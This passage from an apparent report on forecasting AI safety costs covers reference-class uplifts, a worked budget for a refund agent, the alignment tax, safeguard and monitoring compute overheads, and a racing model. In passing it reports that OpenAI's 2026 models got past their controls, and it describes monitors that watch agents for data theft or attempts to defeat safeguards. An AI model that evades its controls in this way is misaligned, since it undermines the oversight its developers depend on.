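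Changes in goals or resources explain most of the other departures from plan. OpenAI apparently withheld computing power that its Superalignment team needed, and Anthropic moved people from the security trial to other security work. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy reflects both new information about tests and governments and a changed view of what one company should promise. These causes are hard for outsiders to separate, because an organization that can't deliver might also say that its priorities changed. Anthropic has promised to try not to weaken a Roadmap goal simply because it can't meet it, which at least gives critics a standard to apply.

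Adding an uplift to the time estimates would not have saved the plans that developers dropped. Extending a team's schedule from 48 months to 60 doesn't help if the team disbands after ten. A deployer waiting for a developer to finish a safeguard has to allow separately for the risk that the developer abandons it.

Public promises are also a biased sample of safety plans. A company's public record may look better than its internal one if it publishes the goals it is most confident of reaching, or worse if it announces ambitious goals to attract researchers or reassure the public. The sample also leaves out delays at developers that announce no dates. Announcing a goal can also change whether a company meets it. Anthropic publishes its goals partly to put pressure on itself, so it may meet them more often than goals it keeps private.

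Even the public Roadmap is incomplete, because Anthropic removes some details to protect its intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. It shares the full text with its full-time employees, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company. A better dataset would list every safety task on an internal schedule, including those the company later dropped, with the first date given for each task and the reason for each change.

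## What would a corrected forecast for an AI agent look like?

The retailer has set aside $200,000 and ten weeks for the safety work on its refund agent, and wants to correct both figures using the results of similar finished projects. No one has collected such results for agents, so the retailer has to use results from another field. Its choice of field can more than double the budget.

### How fusion planners chose a class

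Fusion engineers have the same problem, because nobody has built a fusion power plant. The UK Atomic Energy Authority is designing a prototype called STEP, which has to use reference class forecasting because it is one of the government's major projects. *Reference Class Forecasting and its application to fusion power plant cost estimates* (Brown, Lux and Cowan) reports that the programme collected more than 250 projects from many sectors, worth over $600 billion. *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard* (Woodruff, Durham and colleagues, 2026) lists nuclear fission, large science facilities such as CERN, space missions and major transport projects among them. These projects resemble a fusion plant in novelty and complexity but not in technology. Woodruff and colleagues question whether risks carry over between fields this different, but see no other practical way to base the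 correction on evidence.

STEP keeps the resulting uplift confidential. Brown and colleagues published a check based on public data, which gave an uplift of 118%, but this figure may be wrong. They describe the rise in the cost of Crossrail, a London railway, from £14.8 billion to £18.9 billion as an increase of 128%, when it is 28%. They also give 260% for a high-speed line whose estimate rose from £48 billion to £125 billion, an increase of 160%. If they made the same mistake in their average, the uplift would be 18%, and the retailer would add $36,000 instead of $236,000. The check also used fewer than the 20 to 30 projects that guidance recommends.

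STEP's engineers have had trouble with the inside view too. In *Fusion Power Plant Cost Modeling Uncertainties*, Nawal, Lux and colleagues (2024) report that some cost ranges grew wider as the team understood the design better. At the end of the concept stage they still could not say which distribution the costs followed, so they could not calculate a P80. They published no total cost and used their model only to compare designs by cost. A retailer that could not estimate a total could still work out whether isolating the agent would cost more than monitoring it.

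STEP is expected to start operating in 2040, according to Envirotec's *UK sets out roadmap to commercial fusion with new national strategy* (2026), so nobody will be able to check its correction against the result for a long time. Agent projects take weeks or months, so a company that keeps records could have its own reference class within a few years.

Planners can also test whether two kinds of project belong in the same reference class. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) did this for a deep repository planned in Switzerland. Cost overruns on underground mines were significantly smaller than those on nuclear projects, even though a repository looks a lot like a mine. The median overrun for the deepest mines was zero. Overruns on waste stores and nuclear power plants did not differ significantly, so the analysts combined them. The combined class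 gave a cost uplift of 67% at the P50 and 202% at the P80.

The test was useful for ruling out the mines, but it is weaker evidence that waste stores and power plants belong together. With only 22 waste stores, it could detect only large differences. The combined class also contained 194 power plants, so its uplifts mostly reflect power plants. The retailer would have the same problem if it combined several thousand IT projects with a hundred from aerospace, because the result would be almost the same as for IT alone.

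Some researchers would reject all these borrowed classes. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) argues that the method does not apply when a design is radically different from past ones. Flyvbjerg, however, argues that planners exaggerate how different their projects are. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) calls this uniqueness bias and cites a finding that managers who see their projects as unique perform significantly worse. This doesn't prove the managers wrong, since projects that really are unusual may also be harder.

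Both sides are partly right about the refund agent. Setting permissions and keeping logs are ordinary IT work, but finding out how customers might trick a language model into paying them is much newer. STEP's cost ranges are similarly narrow for electrical equipment, which has an established market, and wide for the magnets, which have few precedents. The retailer could therefore use a smaller correction for the familiar work and a larger one for the rest, if it allows for changes in one part causing rework in another.

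### Three candidate classes

Three kinds of project are plausible models for agent safety work. The IT median comes from the 2022 study of IT overruns. The other IT figures and all the aerospace and defence figures come from *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026).

| Candidate class | Likeness to agent safety work | Data | Uplift it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
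| Ordinary IT projects | Similar staff, tools and linked components | 5,360 projects with planned and actual costs | Cost: about 0% at the P50, just under 50% at the P80 |
| Security and certification work | Same aim of showing that a system is safe enough | Single cases, plus 97 aerospace and 115 defence projects as rough stand-ins | Cost: about 50% at the P80 for defence, more for aerospace |
| Self-driving cars | Act alone among the public, can fail in rare ways, and had no agreed definition of "safe enough" | A few public promises, for time only | Time: from 60% to more than 300% |

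The more closely a reference class resembles agent safety work, the worse its data are. IT projects have by far the best records, but a safety team usually has to give its estimate at an earlier stage than when IT budgets were set, so the IT uplifts are probably too low for safety work.

Aerospace and defence projects had similar average overruns, 60% and 52%, but 42% of the aerospace projects overran by more than half, compared with 20% of the defence projects. Both groups are imperfect comparisons because their figures cover whole projects, and nobody has separated the cost of showing that the product was safe. Self-driving cars are the closest match, but the evidence is a few executives' promises, which aren't enough to estimate a P80 and don't cover planned costs.

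Cantarelli and colleagues suggest that researchers consider defining classes by properties such as complexity as well as by industry. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou separate projects built from repeated standard units, such as solar farms and pipelines, from all others. The average overrun was 12% for the standardized projects and 54% for the rest. A retailer building its fifth agent with the same permission system and monitor might claim a lower uplift on those grounds.

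The comparison is less convincing than it looks because the researchers had no independent measure of standardization, and the four types they classed as standardized were also the four with the smallest average overruns. The retailer would have a better argument if its own first four agents had finished close to budget.

### The forecast for the refund agent

Suppose that overrun ratios for work like this follow a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. Suppose also that the median ratio is 1.3 and the standard deviation of the logarithms, *s*, is 0.6. About two-thirds of projects would then cost between 0.7 and 2.4 times their baseline.

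The median of 1.33 and the *s* of 0.60 are both assumptions. The median lies between the 1.0 of a typical IT project and the factor of about 2 found in several cases of unfamiliar safety work. A lognormal curve with these two values would also reproduce the average overrun in the aerospace data and the share of projects that went over by more than half. That makes the assumptions less arbitrary, but it doesn't show that agent projects overrun the way aerospace projects do.

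The ratio at any percentile is

ratio = median × e^(*z* × *s*)

Here *z* is the percentile's position on a standard bell curve: 0 for the P50, 0.842 for the P80 and 1.645 for the 95th percentile. The mean ratio is the median × e^(*s*²/2). The P80 ratio is 1.3 × e^(0.842 × 0.6), or about 2.15, which makes the P80 budget $431,000. The original $200,000 has a 33% chance of being enough.

The table compares this result with other assumptions about the median and the spread:

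| Assumption | Median | *s* | P50 | Mean | P80 | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.3 | 0.6 | $260,000 | $311,000 | $431,000 | $698,000 |
| Smaller spread | 1.3 | 0.4 | $260,000 | $282,000 | $364,000 | $502,000 |
| Larger spread | 1.3 | 0.8 | $260,000 | $358,000 | $510,000 | $969,000 |
| Class like ordinary IT | 1.0 | 0.45 | $200,000 | $221,000 | $292,000 | $419,000 |
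| Class like self-driving cars | 2.0 | 0.6 | $400,000 | $479,000 | $663,000 | $1,073,000 |

The IT row uses a spread that puts about 18% of projects more than 50% over budget, as in the real data. The self-driving row is much more speculative because its median is a rough guess based on the delays of two services, and it uses those delays in place of costs.

Moving from the IT class to the self-driving class raises the P80 from $292,000 to $663,000. The choice of curve matters far less. If the retailer replaced the lognormal in the main example with the similar log-logistic and kept the same median and spread, the P80 would fall by only $20,000, to $411,000. The retailer should therefore focus on finding comparable projects and asking other companies for their records rather than on refining the statistics.

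If the retailer can't decide between the classes, it can combine them with chosen weights, so that the largest doesn't dominate. Weighting the IT class, the main example and the self-driving class equally gives a P50 of $266,000 and a P80 of $464,000. Choosing the weights also takes judgement, so the retailer should set them before seeing the resulting budget.

A fatter tail would raise the upper figures and the mean. The IT row already understates the mean. Its curve gives $221,000, but the real IT average of 1.73 would give $346,000, which is higher than the P80 for that class. Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted a power law with an exponent of 1.3 to the worst IT overruns in the 2022 data. If the main example had such a tail above its P80, the P80 would stay at $431,000, but the 95th percentile would rise from $698,000 to about $1.25 million and the mean from $311,000 to about $560,000. A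 company planning many agents needs the mean, so it has more reason than the retailer to worry about the tail.

### Adding time, and keeping the forecast current

The same calculation works for the ten-week schedule, but with a smaller spread because delays tend to vary less than costs. In the combined nuclear class from the Swiss analysis, the gap between the P50 and the P80 corresponds to an *s* of about 0.70 for cost and 0.45 for time. The table below uses 0.45, though applying it to agents is again an assumption.

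| Median ratio for time | P50 | P80 | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 weeks | 15 weeks | 21 weeks |
| 1.3 | 13 weeks | 19 weeks | 27 weeks |
| 2.0 | 20 weeks | 29 weeks | 42 weeks |

A budget of $431,000 and a schedule of 19 weeks each have an 80% chance of being enough, but the chance of both being enough is lower. In the nuclear data, the correlation between cost and schedule overruns was 0.39. If the correlation is about as strong for agents, the retailer has roughly a 67% chance of staying within both limits.

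These percentages also assume that the agent eventually launches. If there is a 10% chance that it never becomes safe enough, the chance of launching within 19 weeks falls from 80% to 72%. That 10% can't be estimated from the overrun data, so whoever presents the forecast should explain where it came from.

The retailer might therefore tell its approval committee that the safety work will probably cost around $260,000 and take 13 weeks, and ask it to reserve $431,000 and 19 weeks. The retailer should also record the original estimate of $200,000 and ten weeks, the date, the list of required tests and the class it used, so that the result can help it forecast the next project.

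The forecast should change as the work proceeds. If the team has spent $260,000 and is not finished, the project must be in the more expensive half of the distribution. On the main example's assumptions, the median forecast then rises to $390,000. A manager who instead allows another $20,000 because the team says it is nearly done is using the inside view again.

### Does AI make past results obsolete?

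Most of the projects in these reference classes finished before AI could do much of the work. They can still be useful because the forecast uses their overrun ratios (actual cost divided by planned cost), not the costs themselves. If AI halves both the planned and the actual cost of a project, the ratio stays the same. Old ratios become misleading if AI changes the cost by more or less than planners expect, or if it changes how often the work goes wrong.

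AI has already made some checking much less work. Anthropic's automated red-teaming took a day or two to match the results of human contests that had lasted weeks or months. Computer-checked proofs like the one for the seL4 kernel, which took about 20 person-years, now take much less work too.

Those are jobs where a program can check the answer. The retailer could use similar tools to prove that its payment software never issues two refunds for the same item. But it would still need people to decide what counts as a fair refusal, so a planner should not assume that proofs will reduce that part of the budget.

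Estimates of how much AI saves can also be badly wrong. *Building AI-Intensive Software with AI* (Neves, Gama and Garcia, 2026) describes six students who spent a term building an assistant that explains unfamiliar code to new developers, relying on AI for nearly all of the coding. They logged 35.2 hours of work, which the researchers valued at $235, and spent $69 on tools. The researchers first calculated that the same work would have cost 19.4 times as much without AI, then cut this to 9.9 times after finding two mistakes.

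One mistake was to calculate the coding agent's cost from the amount of text it processed, although the team paid a flat subscription. The other was to estimate the cost of the hypothetical project without AI using wages about 85% above those in the students' region. Correcting the wages seems to explain almost all of the change, since it reduced the hypothetical project's cost from $5,678 to $3,005, while the estimated cost of the real project hardly changed. The subscription mistake also led the researchers to conclude, wrongly, that the choice of AI model dominated the cost.

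Even the corrected figure depends on the students' guess that professionals would have needed 329 hours, and Neves and colleagues treat the figure as a rough signal from one case. A company that divided a $200,000 budget by 19.4, when the true factor was 9.9, would have planned to spend about $10,300 and spent about $20,200. That error alone would have produced an overrun ratio of almost 2.

The students' savings also came mainly from the kind of work that AI does best. They reported that AI helped with about 95% of the code and test writing but only about 20% of the decisions about the system's overall design. Suppose that half of the retailer's $200,000 is for writing code and tests and the other half for judgement that AI doesn't speed up. A tenfold saving on the first half would reduce the total to $110,000, a saving of 45% rather than 90%. If AI made that half only three times cheaper,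 the total would be $133,000, an overrun ratio of 1.2 against the $110,000 plan before any of the usual problems add to the cost.

Other effects of AI raise costs. A more capable model can create risks that earlier tests did not cover, as OpenAI found in 2026 when its models got past their controls. A refund agent poses a much smaller risk, but a new model might find a way around a limit that the old one never tried to bypass. The retailer would then have to repeat its hazard analysis as well as its tests.

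AI may also make safety analysis look faster while making it worse. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) models mathematically what happens when engineers start with a hazard analysis drafted by AI. The draft narrows the range of hazards they consider. They spend much of their time checking it instead of looking for what it missed, and they drop some of their own ideas because the AI didn't include them. Managers who see drafts appear in minutes then shorten the schedule, from 40 hours to 24 in Siddique's example.

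For one reviewer, the share of hazards found is

share found = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *k* × *t* × *h*

Here *a* is the share of hazards that the AI finds, and *h* is the share that a reviewer would find alone. *k* is the fraction of the reviewer's ability that remains after reading the AI's draft, and *t* is the fraction of the original time that remains. Siddique sets *a* at 0.65, *h* at 0.85, *k* at 0.168 and *t* at 0.6. With these values, the AI and the reviewer together find 68% of the hazards, fewer than the 85% that the reviewer would have found alone.

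These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in real safety teams. With Siddique's numbers, most of the loss comes from starting with the AI's draft rather than from the shorter schedule, since the pair would still find only 70% of hazards with the full 40 hours. The result also depends on how good the AI is. Siddique states that an AI finding 74% of hazards would be enough to avoid any loss, but the formula gives about 84%. A model that found 90% would bring the pair's total to 91%, better than the person alone. Many of the studies of AI hazard analysis that Siddique cites tested older models, so current ones may be closer to that level.

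According to the same theory, engineers who finish their own analysis first and then ask the AI what they missed would find about 90% of the hazards. This would improve safety but save no time, because the engineers still do the full analysis themselves. A planner who wants that benefit should budget the full 40 hours plus time to review the AI's suggestions.

Hazards that a team misses don't appear as an overrun in its safety budget. If the retailer cuts its analysis to 24 hours and finds fewer problems, it will have fewer to fix, and the project may finish under budget. Any false refunds caused by the problems it missed will show up later as losses or incident costs. Companies that build a reference class from AI-assisted projects should therefore include the cost of incidents in, for example, the first six months after launch. Otherwise the least thorough projects could make the next forecast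 too low.

Until such records exist, the retailer can reasonably keep the old ratios and assume a wider spread, since AI could raise or lower costs. Raising *s* from 0.6 to 0.8 leaves the P50 at $260,000 but increases the P80 from $431,000 to $510,000. If the retailer also expects AI to save money, it should reduce the $200,000 baseline only by an amount it has measured on its own tasks, then apply the uplift to the lower figure.

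## How does underestimation change the alignment tax?

A company's forecast of its alignment tax, the extra cost of making an AI system safe, can be too low for the same reasons as any other forecast. Development work and delay are the parts most likely to exceed their plans. The computing that safeguards use after launch is easier to measure in advance, and in the best-documented case that computing fell by more than 90%. A company that underestimates the tax will therefore probably pay more of it than planned before the system earns anything.

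### Half as long again

In 2017 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a lower limit for the tax, measured in time. He imagined two projects with the same ideas about making AI capable and similar computing power. One cuts every corner, while the other hurries where it can but is careful enough to have a better than 25% chance of producing an aligned system. Yudkowsky argued that the careful project would normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. If the reckless project takes two years, the careful one needs at least three, and if it takes ten, the careful one needs at least twelve, which is 20% longer.

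Yudkowsky's evidence came from other fields where failure is very serious. Engineers can't repair most space probes after launch, so they check them far more thoroughly beforehand. NASA has written almost bug-free code for some projects, at what he says was 100 times the usual cost per line. Surgeons could work faster if they operated on plants and could let one in ten die. He also gave reasons for the extra time, such as longer testing, slower approval and having to reject quick solutions that would be fine if failure didn't matter. And because a team doesn't know beforehand which part will fail, it has to strengthen all of them.

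These examples make it plausible that safety takes much longer, but they only weakly support the 50% figure. Yudkowsky mostly gave no measurements, and he chose fields known for expensive safety. Better-documented cases fall on both sides of his figure. Aviation consultants put the extra cost of certified software at anything from a quarter to more than double, and the seL4 team's proof multiplied the effort by 2 to 10. Those figures measure effort, which is a poor guide to elapsed time. Ten testers may do in one month what takes one tester ten months, while a two-week wait for outside approval needs almost no labour but can hold up the whole project.

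Yudkowsky expected a careful project to take precautions such as building a separate AI to inspect the main one, keeping its systems away from the internet, and stopping to investigate surprises that a careless project would patch. OpenAI did all three in 2026. Work that fell under both of its pauses that summer took about 1.4 times as long as it otherwise would have, but that figure covers only some of the company's work over three months.

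Yudkowsky also suspected that people who expected alignment to add little time were picturing a project where everything went well. He asked whether anyone would believe that a critical feature affecting the whole product could be finished to a high standard in only 10% more time. Suppose a developer budgets 10% for safety work on a system that would otherwise take 20 months, so the plan is 22 months. If safety work really adds 50%, the project takes 30 months. The overrun ratio for the whole project is 1.36, which looks fairly ordinary, but the safety work alone takes ten months instead of two, a ratio of 5. Most overrun datasets cover whole projects, so they could easily hide an error of this size.

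Yudkowsky's 50% figure is for AI far more powerful than a refund agent, so the retailer has no good reason to use it in its schedule.

### Three kinds of tax

Jan Leike divided the tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). They correspond roughly to the running costs, one-off work and delay in the retailer's budget.

| Tax | Definition | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
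| Performance | What the aligned model does worse than an unaligned baseline | Honest refunds refused, extra computing per request |
| Development | Effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing and pay for human feedback | Hazard analysis, testing |
| Time to deployment | Elapsed time from a pretrained model to a sufficiently aligned one | Weeks spent waiting for clearance |

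Lost performance is hard to compare with salaries, so Leike suggested converting it into computing power. If the aligned model needs *T*% more computing power to match the baseline, the performance tax is *T*%. For example, if the model must always write two answers and keep the better one to match the baseline's single answer, the tax is 100%.

Leike's next example contains a mistake. If the model writes four answers on 10% of tasks, he put the tax at 40%, but this counts all four answers as extra when the model would have written one of them anyway. The other 90% of tasks still need one answer each, so the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 answers per task, and the tax is 30%. In general,

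tax = *p* × (*m* − 1)

where *p* is the share of the computing that gets the more expensive treatment and *m* is how many times as much that treatment costs.

Leike also estimated the development tax for InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. He roughly guessed that the work had cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. The top of that range is four times the bottom, even though the project was finished and he had worked on it. If a company can't say more precisely what its alignment work cost, it can't calculate a useful overrun ratio.

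Most of the cost didn't depend on the size of the model. The same work on a model ten times as expensive to develop would have added only 0.5% to 2% to the development cost. But Leike expected developers to spend more on aligning larger models because they had more at stake, so the percentage might not fall that far.

The time to deployment did fall. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, partly because the team had to collect examples, train the model, gather human comparisons and evaluate the results one after another, fixing problems at each step. By 2022 the team could reuse much of the data and code and produce a fairly good model within three months. But Leike warned that more capable models would eventually need new techniques, for example when people could no longer judge their answers without help from AI. If the new techniques took nine months again, a planner who had allowed three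 months based on recent experience would have an overrun ratio of 3.

He thought a high performance tax would matter less for AI systems doing alignment research, because they don't have to win customers. Suppose this research would cost 1% as much as developing the next model, and a safe research system needs 1,000% more computing power than an unsafe one. The total is then 11% of the development cost, which a developer might accept. But if the research would actually cost 3% before the tax, the total is 33%, because a high tax multiplies any error in the original estimate.

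### What safeguards cost to run

The clearest record of a running cost comes from Anthropic's weapons classifiers. Their computing overhead fell from 23.7% in the first practical version to roughly 1% in the version Anthropic tested on live traffic in December 2025, and refusals fell from 0.38% of requests to 0.05%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) mentions a prototype that preceded both versions and refused far more requests.

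A table in *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the final system's overhead as 3.5%, but this is a percentage of the compute the older classifiers used. If those added 23.7% to the model's compute, the new ones add 3.5% of that, or about 0.8%. A planner who took 3.5% as the overhead on the model would budget about four times the compute the new classifiers need.

| System | Computing, as a share of the older classifiers' | Production requests refused | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts |
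|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 19 |
| One classifier reading question and answer together | 150% | 0.038% | 9 |
| Cheap screen, then a stronger classifier | 27.8% | 0.036% | 9 |
| Final system | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5 |

The refusal rate improved less than the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% suggests. When the team remeasured a version of the older system, it refused only 0.073% of requests, perhaps because the traffic or settings were different. On that comparison, a retailer with 100,000 requests a month would see refusals fall from 73 to 50, and some of those refusals would be correct. The reduction in computing is much larger and harder to attribute to such differences.

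Anthropic also spent a lot on development so that the safeguard would cost less to run. The first improvement made the system more expensive. The team then added the lightweight screen, moved to newer models and made the software more efficient, which together cut the computing by a factor of 5.4. Finally, it replaced the screen with a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity that needs very little computing. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking just the final system.

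Monitoring agents takes more computing. In August 2026 OpenAI put the figure for its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads. Like Anthropic's classifiers, the system starts with detectors that need little computing and passes anything suspicious to later stages. But those later stages examine the agent's actions and reasoning over a whole task, looking for anything from data theft to attempts to defeat safeguards. For a company deploying agents, 20% is probably a closer precedent than 1%.

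According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the 20% figure covers internal research, and OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers. The company didn't disclose how much of its computing it monitors. If it monitored a quarter, monitoring would add 5% to its total computing.

OpenAI then extended similar monitoring to customers. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes it as covering nearly all outside use of the model with tools, at "significant compute cost", but gives no percentage. OpenAI was adding this safeguard while a different one was becoming much cheaper at Anthropic. A developer's total running costs can rise even if every safeguard gets cheaper, because the developer may also add new ones.

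The system card also reports that one part of the automated red-teaming used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours to run the model under attack. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that is $400,000. The attacking models' computing and the testers' salaries would be extra.

Cheaper hardware could reduce running costs further. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, describe a chip for small models, including those that screen prompts and replies. They estimate that each check would take a millisecond or less, 38 to 39 times faster than on Nvidia's B300. Nobody has manufactured the chip yet, so the retailer shouldn't count on it.

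### Concentrating the cost

A developer can also save money by using its most expensive safeguards only where a mistake would be disastrous. If a safe version of an action costs 100 times as much, but only 0.1% of actions need it, the formula gives a tax of 0.001 × 99, or about 10%. The usual objection to very expensive safety measures assumes the developer must apply them to every action.

The arithmetic is right, but it depends heavily on a very small number that somebody has to forecast.

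| Share of computing that gets the 100-fold treatment | Tax |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.2% | 20% |
| 0.5% | 50% |
| 1% | 99% |
| 5.5% | 545% |

The last row uses the share of traffic that Anthropic's probe escalates to a second stage. Anthropic can escalate so much because the second stage takes far less compute to run than the model it protects.

The share of dangerous actions also has to be measured by the computing they use. If they are 0.1% of all actions but each uses ten times as much computing as the average action, they account for about 1% of total computing, and the tax is close to 100%.

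Sorting errors have a similar effect. Suppose a program finds every dangerous action but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would send about 1.1% of all actions for the 100-fold treatment, nearly all of them harmless, and the tax would be 109%. A program that flags fewer actions would save money but might miss dangerous ones, which would then get no extra protection.

Developers can avoid much of the sorting problem by designing the system so that dangerous actions can happen in only one place. The retailer's agent can pay out money only by calling the payments system, so the retailer knows which actions to check. This works less well for leaks of private information. The calendar agent revealed a clinic appointment in an ordinary email, which a sorting program could easily rate as harmless.

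Concentrating the cost therefore lowers the running tax but raises the development tax, because somebody has to build the expensive safeguard, decide where it applies and test whether anything dangerous gets past it. These tasks have few precedents, so their estimates are likely to be among the least reliable in the budget.

### Ability lost and gained

Safety training can also make a model less useful. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a 60-question multiple-choice test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and the model scored 63.33%. When OpenAI counted every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer as correct, the score rose to 90%. Safety training therefore lowered the score by at most 16 questions, and probably by fewer, because the model would have got some of those questions wrong even without the training. Much of this loss is intended, but it also makes the model less useful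 to scientists with a legitimate reason to ask.

Astra also wrongly refused more harmless requests than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the share doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. The outside group SecureBio found a larger increase in its test, where the share of harmless requests blocked rose from 1% to 4.7%. The share of harmful requests blocked also rose, from 66.2% to 82.9%. These are specialized test questions, so a retailer's customers would see refusals at far lower rates.

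How much safeguards hinder a user depends a great deal on who the user is. Security teams sometimes need a working demonstration of an attack to find out whether a flaw matters. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with its standard safeguards and 92% with the access given to vetted users in a special programme. Because the model still has the ability, an approved security firm loses little except the time it spends applying. The safeguards are a much greater obstacle for a firm that needs the model next week and has not applied.

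Outside such specialized subjects, the two goals can improve together. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones. Astra is also a more capable model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the performance tax. Isolating it would require comparing the same model with and without safety training.

*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) goes further, arguing that some alignment methods make a model more useful. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Anthropic found in 2022 that this improved the abilities of large models, but models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) lost some ability. Leike reported that people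 preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 had examples to follow. Alignment had made up for the smaller model's size, although the comparison left out the drawbacks of content restrictions.

Readers of *The case for a negative alignment tax* objected that this kind of training makes the model more helpful but also makes it refuse some requests. A company that trained for helpfulness alone might get an even more useful product, in which case the safety part still carries a positive alignment tax. One reader gave the example of an agent that thinks through the consequences before it acts. If the agent already checks whether an action will work and what it will cost, also checking whether the action is ethical adds a small but nonzero amount of computing.

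Much of this disagreement is about the baseline. The alignment tax can be negative when measured against a raw pretrained model that barely follows instructions, but it is probably positive when measured against the same model trained only to be helpful. The retailer starts with a model the developer has already trained to follow instructions, so the retailer gets that benefit whether or not it does any safety work of its own.

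Some of the retailer's safety work, such as preventing double refunds, would be necessary even without any concern for safety. Suppose $60,000 of the $200,000 safety budget pays for tests that any working refund agent would need. The alignment tax is then the remaining $140,000. If everything in the budget costs 50% more than planned, the retailer has to find another $100,000, but the tax rises by only $70,000. The finance director cares about the $100,000, but the $70,000 is the right figure for comparing safe agents with careless ones.

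### From 25% to 38.5%

Forecasting errors are probably larger for development and delay than for computing. A company can measure a safeguard's computing overhead on a few thousand requests before it commits to a budget, but it can't sample the last month of red-teaming in the same way, because nobody knows beforehand what the testers will find. After launch, engineers have a continuing reason to reduce the computing overhead because it appears on every bill, whereas the company can't recover money already spent on late development.

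The limited evidence supports the same conclusion. Windows, nuclear plants, European standards and Anthropic's security trial all ran well past their planned dates. Computing overheads fell dramatically for Anthropic's classifiers, but those are one family of safeguards at one company, and OpenAI's monitoring suggests that new overheads can replace old ones. Safeguards also require ongoing work from people, and the time this takes has shown no comparable fall.

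Suppose a company is building an AI system that would cost $10 million without safety work. It plans to spend $1 million on developing safeguards and $0.5 million on running them, and expects to lose $1 million because the system will launch later. The planned tax is 25%. Development and delay then come in at 1.8 times their plan, and running costs at half:

| Part of the tax | Planned | Actual ÷ planned | Actual |
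|---|---|---|---|
| Development | $1.0 million | 1.8 | $1.8 million |
| Running | $0.5 million | 0.5 | $0.25 million |
| Delay | $1.0 million | 1.8 | $1.8 million |
| Total | $2.5 million | 1.54 | $3.85 million |
| Tax on a $10 million system | 25% | | 38.5% |

The factors of 1.8 and 0.5 are assumptions. The first is a little below the factor of about 2 in several cases of unfamiliar safety work, and most of those cases measured time rather than money. The second is a much smaller fall than Anthropic achieved with its classifiers. Other assumptions give quite different results:

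| Change to the example | Resulting tax |
|---|---|
| Development and delay are 1.3 times their plan instead of 1.8 | 28.5% |
| Running costs fall to zero | 36% |
| Running costs double instead of halving | 46% |
| The $10 million system itself overruns by 40% | 27.5% |
| The planned $2.5 million is $0.5 million for development, $1.5 million for running and $0.5 million for delay | 25.5% |

Even if the safeguards cost nothing to run, the savings would not cover the overruns in the main example, because running costs were only a fifth of the plan. Halving the running costs would save $250,000, which would cover a 12.5% overrun on the other two parts, but any larger overrun would raise the tax.

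If the rest of the system also costs more than forecast, the alignment tax rises less as a percentage, because the same safety cost is compared with a more expensive product. A developer that reports its tax only as a percentage could therefore appear to have forecast it well even if it had greatly underestimated both costs.

The cost of delay is the least certain of the three. If the company expects to lose $100,000 in profit for each week it waits, a delay of 18 weeks instead of ten costs $1.8 million instead of $1 million. But staff and computers don't have to sit idle. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that in the week after OpenAI moved Astra into more secure systems, the computing assigned to models of that class fell by 59.2%, while computing for other models rose by 17.2%. Some of the computing taken from Astra's class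 presumably produced progress elsewhere, so counting all of it as a loss would overstate the tax.

The last row of the table matters most to a company with a heavily used product. The plan in that row has the same 25% total as the main example, and the estimates are wrong by the same factors, but the tax barely changes because most of it is running cost. A company with few users pays for nearly the same hazard analysis and red-teaming but has little running cost to save on, so it bears almost the full effect of an overrun.

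## Does underestimating safety lead competitors to cut corners?

Competition can push developers to cut corners even when they know exactly how much safety work they need. Underestimating that work makes the problem worse mainly when a developer's lead is long enough to finish the safety work it planned, but not all the work it turns out to need. Nobody knows how often that happens, because developers rarely publish their safety schedules.

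### A race in which nobody misjudges the cost

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of the pressure to cut corners on safety. In it, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so the risk depends only on the winner's safety level.

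A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All *n* teams choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the wins it would have had anyway are now riskier, which costs it *d*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance at

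*s* = *µ*/(*e* × *n*)

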